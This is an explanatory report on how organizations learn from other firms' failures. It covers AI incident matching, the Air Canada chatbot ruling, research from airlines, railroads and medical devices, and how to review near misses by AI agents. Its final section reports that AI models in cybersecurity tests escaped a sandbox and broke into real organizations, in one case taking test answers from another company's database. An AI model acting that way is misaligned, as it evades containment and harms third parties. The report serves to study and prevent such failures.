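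Comparing the text of incident reports also has problems. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* describes a tool for this that the AI Incident Database has had since 2022. Editors used it to check whether the database already covered a newly submitted event, but it is less useful for finding lessons. For example, *Incident 639*, the entry on Air Canada, lists three incidents as similar: a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, a collection of Tesla crashes, and a case of defamation by a search engine's autocomplete.

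Kornilova and colleagues describe a method that compares what the systems are for. It has three stages:

1. A language model writes a short purpose statement for each incident, as someone might have written it before the system launched.
2. A language model also writes one for each of the company's AI uses. It works from the company's own inventory and leaves out details such as data handling and approvals.
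3. Software converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for incidents whose numbers are close to those of the company's use.

The rewriting is necessary because incident reports mostly describe failures while company documents describe plans, so the originals may have little in common even when the systems do the same job. The Air Canada statement might read "answers customers' questions about fares and refunds," and the insurer's might read "answers policyholders' questions about cover and claims." The method should place these close together even though they share few important words. Companies can also use the method without revealing everything about their systems.

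Kornilova is director of machine learning at Trustible, which developed the method and sells AI governance software. Trustible (2026) announced in January that it was leading the database's first group of corporate sponsors and would build the incident data into its product. It therefore stands to gain if companies decide they need continuous matching. The database's editors state that Trustible did not sponsor the blog post, and the post describes some of the method's limits. The language model may misstate a system's purpose, and a use with no matches isn't necessarily safe, because the database mostly covers events that attracted attention.

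But the post gives no accuracy figures, so a buyer can't tell how many relevant incidents the method misses. The insurer could first run a small trial by choosing 20 incidents that its own staff consider relevant and checking how many the software finds. If the insurer uses AI in only a few ways, it could also write the purpose statements itself and search the database by hand.

Chatbots with the same purpose can fail for different reasons. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a shop whose chatbot offered a customer a discount it had no authority to give. The customer placed a large order and paid a deposit, and the owner had to cancel the order and refund the deposit. The insurer's assistant has a similar purpose to both this chatbot and Air Canada's, but keeping policy documents current wouldn't stop a chatbot from inventing discounts. To prevent that, the insurer would have to limit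 what the assistant can offer and check any offer before it reaches the customer.

### Choosing a safeguard and testing it

The team can now check which of the conditions behind the Air Canada case also apply to the insurer. The insurer's rules change, and it will keep them in several places, including its contracts, its website and whatever the assistant uses. Customers will act on the assistant's answers, perhaps by paying for repairs or letting a deadline pass. The team also finds that nobody is sure who will update the assistant after a rule changes.

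On a quick reading, the lesson of the case seems to be to add a disclaimer that the assistant may make mistakes and that customers should check the policy. The law firm McMillan recommended disclaimers, though it warned that they might not fully protect a company. Belanger reported experts' view that a warning might have saved Air Canada from liability.

The case is some evidence against relying on a warning. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct rule, but Moffatt still relied on the answer. This was only one customer, and a link is not the same as a warning, but both safeguards depend on customers checking an answer they have little reason to doubt.

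A better lesson is to require the assistant to answer from the current policy text and make a named person responsible for keeping that text up to date. The assistant would find the relevant clause and quote it alongside any explanation. If it couldn't find a relevant clause, it would pass the question to an employee. The person responsible for the text would have to approve every change to the rules the assistant uses, and could switch the assistant off.

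The insurer would need to adapt this, because its newest policy text isn't always the right one. A customer who bought cover last year may still have last year's terms, so the assistant must first find out which contract applies.

The tribunal's reasoning favors this approach. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers held that Air Canada had to take reasonable care to ensure its statements were accurate, whether they came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, but Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons took the ruling to mean that the airline was better placed than the customer to make sure the information was right. An owner and an up-to-date source give that work to the company instead of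 leaving it to the customer, as a disclaimer does.

The ruling is a limited guide to the law. A commentary on the lawyer Barry Sookman's website, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), criticizes Rivers for not explaining why the airline was negligent, which leaves other companies unsure how much care is enough. Sookman told National Magazine that customers who know they are dealing with an unreliable AI might find it harder to show that trusting it was reasonable. A disclaimer might therefore still help a company in court.

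Later cases suggest that companies shouldn't count on a disclaimer. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai) examines four recent cases from China, Germany and the United States and concludes that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing false outputs. The insurer could reasonably include a disclaimer as well, as long as nobody treats it as the fix.

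To test the safeguard, the team should try to reproduce the failure. It could shorten a claim deadline from 90 days to 60 in a test copy of the policy, leave the old version in another folder, and ask the assistant about the deadline in many ways. It should first run the test with the safeguard switched off. If the assistant never gives the old deadline in that run, the test can't show that the safeguard works.

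An assistant that makes no errors in testing may still make many in use. If it answers 300 independent questions without an error, the team can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 1 percent (3 ÷ 300). At 200,000 questions a year, a 1 percent error rate would still mean 2,000 wrong answers. The estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble those real customers ask, which the team can check against past calls and emails.

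The team also needs to test the owner's part. It could make a harmless change to a real rule while the owner is on vacation and measure how long the assistant takes to give the new answer.

### Dismissing the case or copying the wrong remedy

The conditions that the team identified don't depend on a company's industry or the quality of its model, though the insurer's managers might dismiss the case because Air Canada is an airline, its chatbot was old, and the insurer is buying a much better model. A better model can still quote an outdated document, and may do so more convincingly.

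People who make this mistake usually cite the industry, the vendor or the age of the technology, but can't name a condition that was necessary for the failure and is absent from their own firm. The managers of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant made a similar mistake when they expected cracks to appear at older plants first. The insurer could require anyone who dismisses a case to write down the missing condition and how they checked. "Our assistant reads its rules from the same file as the website" would be a good reason, if someone had confirmed it.

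The opposite mistake is to accept that the case is relevant but copy a remedy for the wrong cause. Suppose the team believes the reports that the chatbot fabricated its policy, and pays extra for a model that rarely makes things up. If the real cause was an outdated reply, the new model could still repeat the insurer's own outdated documents. Or the team might conclude that Air Canada's script was old and update its own documents, but let the assistant answer from memory, and possibly make up a policy, when it can't find the right document.

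A remedy of this kind can pass its own test without fixing the failure. For example, the new model might score very well on a test of invented facts but still give the old deadline the first time a rule changes. The team can catch this before launch by testing each possible cause: an outdated document, a confusing clause, and a question that the documents don't answer. When nobody knows which cause was real, the safest choice is a set of safeguards that handles all of them. Using the current policy text deals with outdated documents, quoting the clause helps customers and staff spot a confusing one, and an employee can take questions that the documents don't answer.

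More serious failures require the same care. The incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 had different causes, so a firm that copied one laboratory's fix could still have been vulnerable to another's problem.

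## What older industries show about learning from rivals' failures

In 1995 British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector. Five years later an Air France Concorde crashed, and investigators found that Air France had not made those changes. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) mention the case in *Learning from Complexity* to show how unevenly airlines learn, even in a heavily regulated industry.

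One case can't show whether firms usually learn from each other, so researchers have tested whether railroads, airlines, banks, hospitals and manufacturers do better after others have failed. The effect of learning is hard to isolate because many industries get safer anyway. If every railroad buys better brakes, each will have fewer accidents in the years after its rivals' accidents, even if its staff never read about them.

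### Whether firms respond at all

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medical device reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept secret. For about twenty years, the FDA let the makers of certain devices report deaths, injuries and malfunctions in summaries that it didn't publish. Even a former FDA deputy commissioner hadn't known about them. In June 2019, three months after journalists revealed the program, the FDA ended it and released 6 million reports on 102 types of product.

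After the release of previously hidden reports of device failures, manufacturers could read about one another's old failures and could no longer hide their own. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Cunningham and Kao, 2025) compared the types of device that had hidden reports with types that had none, before and after the release. Applications to sell new devices fell by 19 percent in the affected markets.

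The paper attributes most of the fall in applications to news about competitors. Applications dropped when the FDA released the reports, not earlier, when companies were already losing the ability to hide them. The drop was specifically a response to competitors' failures, and it spread to technologically similar products that had no hidden reports of their own.

Companies mostly responded by avoiding the affected markets. Established manufacturers moved their research to other products, while newcomers introduced safer, more novel devices. This is good evidence that firms act on rivals' failures once they can see them. But the main result counts applications rather than injuries, so it can't show whether patients were better off. Some companies may also have stayed away only because they expected lower sales, since customers could read the reports too.

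Firms may even learn more from other firms' failures than from their own. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, found this among US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. This is surprising, since a railroad knows far more about its own accidents than about those of other railroads.

Heart surgeons showed a similar pattern. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009 as they took up a new way of doing bypass operations without stopping the heart. The study covered 6,516 operations and counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in the hospital. It adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

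In the 2012 draft of the study, each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19 percent higher odds that the next patient would die, while each death among colleagues' patients at the same hospital was associated with about 3.5 percent lower odds. Colleagues' successes made no detectable difference. Surgeons also seemed to learn more from their own failures when their colleagues had failed more often.

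KC and colleagues explain this with a theory from psychology that people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon may blame bad luck when their own patient dies, but will look for a mistake when a colleague's patient dies. But the same habit could also prevent learning, because a manager who blames a rival's AI failure on incompetence may conclude that a competent firm has nothing to worry about.

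The result for colleagues' failures is fairly weak. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. The researchers also couldn't tell which colleagues' cases each surgeon knew about.

### A statistical trap

Many studies in this field add up a firm's past successes and failures and test whether the totals predict what happens next. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this method can indicate learning where there is none. They generated 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. Past failures had no effect on later ones in these data, but applying the standard method still produced a result in which they made later failures significantly less likely.

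This happens because any such record consists of runs of successes, each ending in a failure. Within a run, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes climbs, and the failure always comes when the number of successes is at its highest. The method therefore makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure. Past failures then have to appear to lower it, because otherwise the predicted failure rate would keep climbing as successes piled up. Arithmetic alone produces what looks like complacency after success and learning after failure.

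Running totals also drift over time in a way that makes the usual tests of significance too easy to pass.

Bennett and Snyder then tried the method on US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. It seemed to show that transplant centers learned from patients' deaths, but random data produced an apparent effect about twice as large. When they looked at recent operations instead of running totals, they found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a patient was slightly more likely to die within a day of the operation if the center's previous patient had.

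The paper lists earlier studies of railroads, rocket launches, surgeons and airlines that used similar methods. It doesn't claim to refute those studies, since each departs from the standard method in ways that might avoid the problem.

The trap matters most for claims about learning from one's own failures. A rival's failure doesn't end a firm's own run of successes, so the same arithmetic doesn't guarantee a result, although the drift in running totals could still mislead. The trap also can't easily explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it would make them appear to improve. The evidence on rivals' failures is less vulnerable to this criticism than the evidence on a firm's own, but it comes from a modest number of mostly observational studies.

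### How close the failure has to be

Firms seem to learn more from failures nearby. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied US commercial banks and measured learning by survival. Failures and near-failures in a bank's local market did more to help it survive than those elsewhere, whether the troubled institution was another bank or a thrift (a savings institution).

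Survival is an imperfect measure of learning, because a bank may do better after a neighbor closes by picking up its customers. But other banks' near-failures improved survival more than their failures did, even though a bank that recovers still competes. This makes learning a more plausible explanation for at least part of the effect. For thrifts, though, failures and near-failures helped equally.

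A nearby failure is easier to hear about and more likely to apply. In the surgeon study, KC and colleagues found that failures at other Massachusetts hospitals had no significant effect, even though surgeons there were doing the same operation and their failures should have been just as relevant. Hearing about a case, or being able to ask about it, may therefore matter as much as having the same job. But the researchers also adjusted for the month of each operation, which would hide any lesson that reached every surgeon in the state at once.

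Firms in different lines of business may also learn from each other. In *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events*, Maslach, Branzei and colleagues (2018) studied 13 large medical device companies that filed reports in the FDA's public database every month from 1997 to 2012. They estimated how each company's number of reports changed as it gained experience, and how closely this pattern matched the other companies'. Companies with a closer match went on to report fewer failures. The 13 companies made different types of devices, which the researchers intended as a hard test of whether companies learn from each other.

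This evidence is indirect, since something that affected the whole industry could also have made the companies' records move together. The researchers adjusted for regulation and the general trend, but they couldn't rule out every such influence. Fewer reports may not mean fewer failures, because a manufacturer doesn't have to report an event it blames on the user. When the researchers corrected for having chosen only companies that reported every month, the estimated effect shrank by almost two-thirds but remained significant.

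Their interviews with 12 people in the industry are more useful to someone setting up this work. Managers seldom used the database to follow their direct competitors' failures, which they heard about from personal contacts and from salespeople who talked to doctors. They used it to find out how a type of device could fail and to plan how to respond. They also noticed when their own company had a kind of failure that nobody else was reporting, and tried to find out why.

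Two companies that use the same AI model share a risk that two banks in the same town may not, because a fault in the model can affect both. But they may use it for very different jobs, which limits what they can learn from each other. AI deployers also tend to lack the contacts that device makers had. A hospital's AI team may know nobody at the other hospitals that bought the same product. But the vendor's staff visit all of them, and a customer can ask for an introduction.

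### A reason to look and people to do it

Companies don't always pay attention to their rivals' failures. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the largest US freight railroads, using accident costs as the measure. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its target, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads' than when the rate was close to the target.

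Their preferred explanation is that a firm near its target keeps refining what it already does, while a firm that has missed its target searches more widely. They describe this effect for any departure from the target, including when a railroad is much safer than it planned to be. However, outsiders can't easily observe what accident rate a railroad was aiming for, and one expensive wreck can distort a year's accident costs.

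Deployers can easily miss this condition because many companies have never set a target for how often their AI systems may fail. A company that hasn't decided how many wrong answers it will accept can't tell when it has too many. The home insurer from the last section could decide that its assistant should misstate a policy no more than once in 2,000 answers, check a sample every month, and search for other companies' failures whenever the result is well off the target. It should probably also search on a fixed schedule, because it may be on target only through luck.

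A firm also needs people who can use what they find. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They measured learning by the number of these events per 100,000 departures. Generalists, the airlines that flew many types of aircraft, had fewer accidents as the industry gained experience, but specialists, which flew only one or a few types, did not.

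Generalists may have better access to information about the industry and may be more likely to have departments that analyze it. Regulators may also put more pressure on them. Management researchers call an organization's ability to understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity, which depends on what the organization already knows. An airline with its own safety analysts has more absorptive capacity than one where a busy chief pilot reads the accident reports.

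But this isn't direct evidence of learning from rivals' accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the industry's experience by the total miles that all airlines had flown, and that total rose as aircraft improved and rules became stricter. The generalists may have bought the better aircraft sooner.

If the explanation is right, it is bad news for small firms. The specialists had 7.42 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 2.82 for the generalists, so they had more to learn from other airlines but seemed to learn less. Similarly, a small company that buys an AI product probably has nobody whose job is to read about other companies' AI failures. Unlike a small airline, it may also have nobody who understands the technology.

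### Causes that somebody has worked out

The main finding of the airline study concerns the causes of accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and calculated how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. The formula is

variety = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores 0. If an accident had two mechanical causes and one pilot error, the score is 0.64, and if it had one mechanical cause, one pilot error and one maintenance error, the score is 1.10.

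Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in variety, a typical difference between airlines, was associated with about 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, a large effect given the average of 4.07. The effect applied mainly to specialist airlines.

An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how this might work. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane and had an accident. Within a year, maintenance workers forgot to replace the covers on a plane's engines after a repair, and both engines lost their oil in flight. Because the two accidents were so different, the airline looked for something they had in common instead of blaming the pilot for one and the workers for the other. It found that everyone was under pressure to leave on time.

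Airlines learned much less from repeating the same failure. Past failures of one type reduced later failures of that type only when the accidents had a single cause.

The benefit of variety may have another explanation: a thorough investigation usually finds more causes than a quick one, so an airline may improve because of the investigation rather than the variety. This would still be a reason to investigate failures properly. Similarly, companies in the device study that took longer to report their failures seemed to learn more from them, perhaps because they used the time to find out what had happened.

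These results concern a firm's own failures, but a firm that has had only a few could study other firms' failures to get more variety. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalist airlines may do this, although they didn't test it. An AI team could compare five failures with different immediate causes and look for what the organizations had in common, such as a launch date that nobody was willing to move.

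The team will have much less information than the airlines did. US accident investigators had written a report on each event, and two people who independently read those reports agreed closely on the causes, scoring 0.87 where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts who rated the severity of AI incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative agreed much less, although severity ought to be easier to judge than cause. A team comparing AI incidents will often be comparing journalists' guesses, so it should concentrate on conditions visible from outside, such as whether anyone checked the system's work before a customer relied on it.

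### How long a lesson lasts

Lessons from failure seem to last longer than lessons from success. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they found that organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

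Nobody can measure knowledge directly, so these percentages come from a statistical model of how past launches affected later ones. Bennett and Snyder's warning also applies to this study, and these results concern an organization's own failures. The general idea is still plausible, because people write more down after a disaster. After the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA had investigated very little the year before, when the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation, the same problem that later destroyed Columbia.

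Airlines' lessons may have faded faster. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fit best when it gave full weight to accidents from one year earlier, two-thirds weight to those from two years earlier and one-third to those from three years earlier.

Even three years is a long time in AI. An airline will probably still be flying the same type of aircraft, but a software vendor may have replaced the model behind its product several times, perhaps without telling customers. A lesson such as "this model misreads tables" could be out of date before a competitor hears about it. Worse, the competitor might keep an expensive safeguard against a fault that no longer exists and have none against the new model's faults.

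Lessons about how people use AI should last much longer than lessons about a particular model, because a company can forget to update its assistant's documents whichever model it uses. A firm can handle both kinds by writing down what each lesson depends on. It should retest the lessons that depend on the model whenever the model changes, but it doesn't need to retest one that depends on who approves changes to the policy text.

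### Somebody to carry the lesson

A railroad can learn from an accident on another railroad's tracks by copying what the other railroad did afterward or by adopting an outside investigating agency's recommendations. It may also have to follow a new rule that regulators wrote after seeing the same kind of accident at many companies. Dahlin and Baum compared these routes and found that railroads learned from others' accidents through recommendations and regulation. They concluded that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own."

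Railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own largely because somebody else had studied the accidents and told them what to do. When a regulator orders every railroad to replace a faulty part, accidents will fall even at a company where nobody knows the reason for the order. The railroad result therefore gives little encouragement to a firm that plans to learn by reading about its competitors.

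Evidence from airlines also suggests that outsiders matter. Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is an Island*, studied large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011. They found that the strength and activity of monitoring by organizations that oversee the whole industry or draw lessons for it influenced how fast airlines learned from failure. They consider such outside forces a major driver of improvement. However, a country with a strong aviation regulator may also have richer airlines, newer planes and better-trained pilots, and it is hard to adjust for all of these in such comparisons.

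The FDA released millions of reports without telling medical device makers what to change in their products. The companies still reacted, but many did so by leaving the market. Firms may be able to learn from raw reports that something is dangerous, but need an investigator to tell them how to do it safely. That would explain why publishing reports led to withdrawals among device makers while recommendations led to fewer accidents in the other industry, though the two industries differ in too many ways to prove it.

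AI currently meets this condition less well than any of the others. Outside self-driving cars, AI failures rarely get an official investigator, and the incident databases don't recommend what other companies should do. A developer can partly fill the gap by sending all its customers the same warning, but it may be reluctant to publicize its product's faults.

Until such a body exists, a deployer will have to do some of the work itself. The railroads learned more from outside agencies' recommendations than from those agencies' analyses, so a monthly digest of AI incidents probably won't change much. Whoever reads the incident reports should turn each relevant report into a specific instruction, such as "support staff must approve any refund the assistant offers," and send it to the person who can carry it out.

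## Using near misses before they become accidents

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a near miss that could have taught the nuclear industry how to avoid the accident at Three Mile Island. Catherine Tinsley, who studies how people process risk, writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. But most near misses don't lead to a disaster, so people get used to them.

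Near misses are more common than accidents because an accident usually needs several things to go wrong together, while a near miss needs only some of them. If a safeguard stops 99 out of 100 dangerous events, a firm will have 99 near misses for every accident. According to a Brigham Young University press release on Newswise, crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, but very few of these errors lead to an accident. A firm could therefore learn far more from its near misses than from its accidents, with almost no loss, but firms tend to learn less from them.

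### Why a narrow escape looks like a success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss much like the one who succeeded, and rated both significantly differently from the one who failed. The paper defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure, so participants were giving the manager credit for luck.

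Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. In a task shown in the Dillon and Tinsley online supplement, students planned a vehicle's daily operations for a payoff and could look up estimates of wheel damage. In one experiment, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people who had near-miss information made riskier choices than those who didn't.

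To explain this, the paper distinguishes calculated risk, such as a 20 percent chance of failure, from felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. After a near miss, people felt safer but hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore quote the right figure and still act as if it were smaller. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people calculate risk by applying rules, whereas felt risk comes from mental associations, so remembering that things turned out fine can make the next attempt seem safer.

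A near miss can justify feeling slightly safer, since every escape is some evidence that the danger is small. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, which averages 20 percent. After one escape, the average should fall to 18.75 percent, too small a drop to justify a much bolder plan. A manager who already knew the true figure shouldn't lower it at all. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an alternative explanation, and concluded that people's sense of risk could fall without a matching change in their probability estimate.

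Near misses don't always make people complacent. Dillon-Merrill's *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated. The unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in their decisions about the next hurricane, Fran. Dillon-Merrill and her colleagues found that the response depends on how people interpret the near miss. People tend to take fewer precautions the next time if they see a disaster that they avoided, which she calls a "resilient" near miss, and more if they see a disaster that almost happened, which she calls a "vulnerable" one. The same event can often be described either way.

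### The near misses that airlines ignored

The airline industry probably pays more attention to near misses than any other, so it is a good test of whether real organizations have the same problem. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with its own record at other times, so lasting differences between airlines can't explain the results.

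Airlines improved after accidents, including those at other airlines. They also improved after near misses with obvious danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have stopped.

In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen says that airlines learned from near misses in categories known to have caused accidents. So an airline could collect thousands of reports and still overlook a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

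The airlines may have been right to ignore some of these events. If a type of near miss is harmless, examining it won't prevent accidents, so the study would show no improvement. But a type that has caused no accidents so far isn't necessarily harmless. In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The same kind of approach had worked before, but this time the plane crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station.

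A count of near misses can't show which types matter. Georgetown University describes a month of monitoring at four airports, during which no aircraft collided on the taxiways but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. This happened 21 times at Atlanta and five times at Memphis. But Memphis had far fewer aircraft passing one another, so its rate was about 30 per 100,000 interactions, compared with eight at Atlanta. A higher rate could mean that an airport is more dangerous or that it is better at handling aircraft close together. To find out which, someone would have to examine what kept the aircraft apart each time.

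If airlines take a near miss seriously only when they know that similar events have caused accidents, then an accident at one organization can help others decide which of their own near misses to investigate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. That case gives other companies a reason to re-examine any attempts by their own AI agents to delete something they shouldn't.

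### What the famous ratios can support

Safety trainers often say that for every serious injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. The figures come from H. W. Heinrich's 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Frank Bird later produced a similar ratio, 1:10:30:600. His study covered 1,753,498 accidents at 297 companies, according to *Professional Safety* (2007). People usually draw these ratios as a triangle, and many conclude that reducing the small events at the bottom will reduce the deaths at the top by the same proportion.

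In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found that most people misunderstand its injury ratio. Heinrich counted an injury as "major" if someone reported it to an insurer or the state compensation official. A minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. Most of the major injuries weren't even fractures, so the ratio doesn't measure how many near misses there are for each death.

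Heinrich also kept changing the description of the 330 events. In the first edition they all had the same cause. In the second they were "of the same kind," and in the third they also involved the same person. Heinrich never explained these changes, and Manuele couldn't find the original records. The fourth edition mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of them would have injured nobody (300 ÷ 330 × 5,000), and companies rarely kept files on such events.

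A single ratio can't fit every hazard. Manuele points out that, under such a ratio, a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

Reducing small accidents doesn't reduce large ones equally. Manuele cites US workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003. The number of claims fell, but claims above $50,000 fell only about one-fifth as much as those below $2,000.

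Research still partly supports the triangle. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) followed more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death. But whether the numbers formed a triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found that low-severity incidents at US mines could predict deaths in a later year, with some caveats.

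These findings are compatible with Manuele's. A badly run mine probably has more sprained ankles and more deaths, so an inspector can use the number of sprains to help decide which mine to visit, but preventing sprains won't stop the roof from collapsing.

An AI deployer can use its near misses in the same way, to decide which teams and systems to examine first. But it can't conclude from 300 blocked commands that a disaster is due, or that halving the blocked commands would halve the risk.

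### Reviewing a near miss by an AI agent

Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to clear old records from a test database. A settings file mistakenly points to the live database, so the agent issues a command to delete customers' orders. A permission check blocks the command because the agent's account can't delete live data. An engineer corrects the settings file, and the job finishes ten minutes late.

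The company will probably forget this event unless it has defined near misses in advance, because an engineer who decides afterward will see a job that finished successfully. A workable definition might be "any action by an AI system that would have caused a serious loss if a safeguard, a person or luck had not prevented it." Wei and Heim distinguish near misses from hazards. The wrong setting was a hazard before the agent ran, and the company should fix such hazards without waiting for a near miss.

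The reviewer should next record what stopped the event, which in this case was the permission check. The agent hadn't noticed its mistake, and no employee had looked at the command. The record matters because a later change to the permissions would remove the only protection known to have worked.

The reviewer then has to ask what would have happened without the check. Suppose the team finds that nothing else would have stopped the command. The latest backup was 14 hours old, and nobody had ever tried to restore one. At 3,000 orders a day, spread evenly, the company would have lost about 1,750 orders even if the backup had worked. The team also learns that the agent's account had limited permissions only because it was new, and that four other agents at the company could have deleted the same data.

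Two managers can both read the report correctly and still respond differently. One concludes that the control worked and closes the case, since the settings file is already fixed. The other concludes that only one control prevented the loss, and so takes delete permissions away from the other four agents, tests the backup, and requires an employee to approve any deletion of live data.

The difference can be large. Suppose the company's agents issue such a command 20 times a year, and the check fails once in 500 times because somebody has granted temporary access. The company can then expect an average of one loss every 25 years. If an employee's approval would catch 19 out of 20 of the commands that get past the check, the average falls to one loss every 500 years. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but an engineer in a hurry could both grant the access and skip the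 approval.

Sometimes the first manager's response is enough, and the review is useful because it makes somebody check. If the team had found a recently tested backup and a working approval step, it could reasonably have closed the case.

The company should also review near misses by type, perhaps once a month. One blocked deletion looks like a slip, but eight from different teams may show that they all copied the same faulty settings file. The reviewer should divide each count by the number of tasks the agents performed. Even then, a rising rate may only mean that people are reporting more. The Shostack + Friends Blog quotes a New York Times report that near misses in NASA's database of confidential aviation reports had more than doubled in a decade, though it was unclear whether flying had become more dangerous.

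Dillon and Tinsley's first experiment suggests another precaution. The reviewer could read what happened up to the moment the check blocked the command, and judge the decisions before learning how the event ended. This would make the reviewer less likely to give anyone credit for luck.

According to Design World, Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better and used them more when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of its projects. Dillon and Tinsley think organizations miss a chance to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near misses. But a manager who expects punishment may not report one. Wei and Heim describe the same conflict in government reporting systems, where the prospect of a fine can deter people from volunteering information. AI agents ease this problem a little, because software can log a blocked command even if nobody reports it. The company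 still depends on its staff to report the mistakes they catch themselves.

### Too many reports to read

Engineers may object that AI agents run into permission errors all day, and that a reviewer who has to read thousands of harmless ones will miss the few that matter. The tens of thousands of agent incidents that Axios reported in September 2026 would overwhelm any small team that tried to investigate each one.

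Nobody has to read every blocked action. Suppose a company logs 10,000 of them in a month. Software could pick out those that would have deleted live data, sent private data outside the company or spent money. If there are 60, a reviewer can read them all, starting with those that only one safeguard stopped. The reviewer can then read a random sample of 200 from the rest.

The random sample is there to avoid the airlines' mistake, since software that sorts events by known dangers will discard a new kind of danger every time. If an overlooked type makes up 1 percent of the remaining events, a monthly sample of 200 has about an 87 percent chance of catching it. If it makes up only 0.1 percent, the chance is about 18 percent in one month and 91 percent over a year. Because sampling finds rare problems slowly, a rare event that could ruin the company needs its own rule in the software.

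Even when the problem appears in the sample, the reviewer may mistake it for another harmless error. Whenever another company reports an accident, the reviewer should therefore search the old logs for similar events, including logs that nobody thought worth reading at the time.

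## How AI developers and users have responded to one another's failures

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its old test records because of another company's accident and found that its own models had broken into three organizations.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's database.

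### From one laboratory to the next

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified three incidents by July 24. It started notifying the affected organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest in April, models attacked real organizations. Each run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude got into a live database and reached several hundred rows of data. Anthropic had managed to contact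 two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

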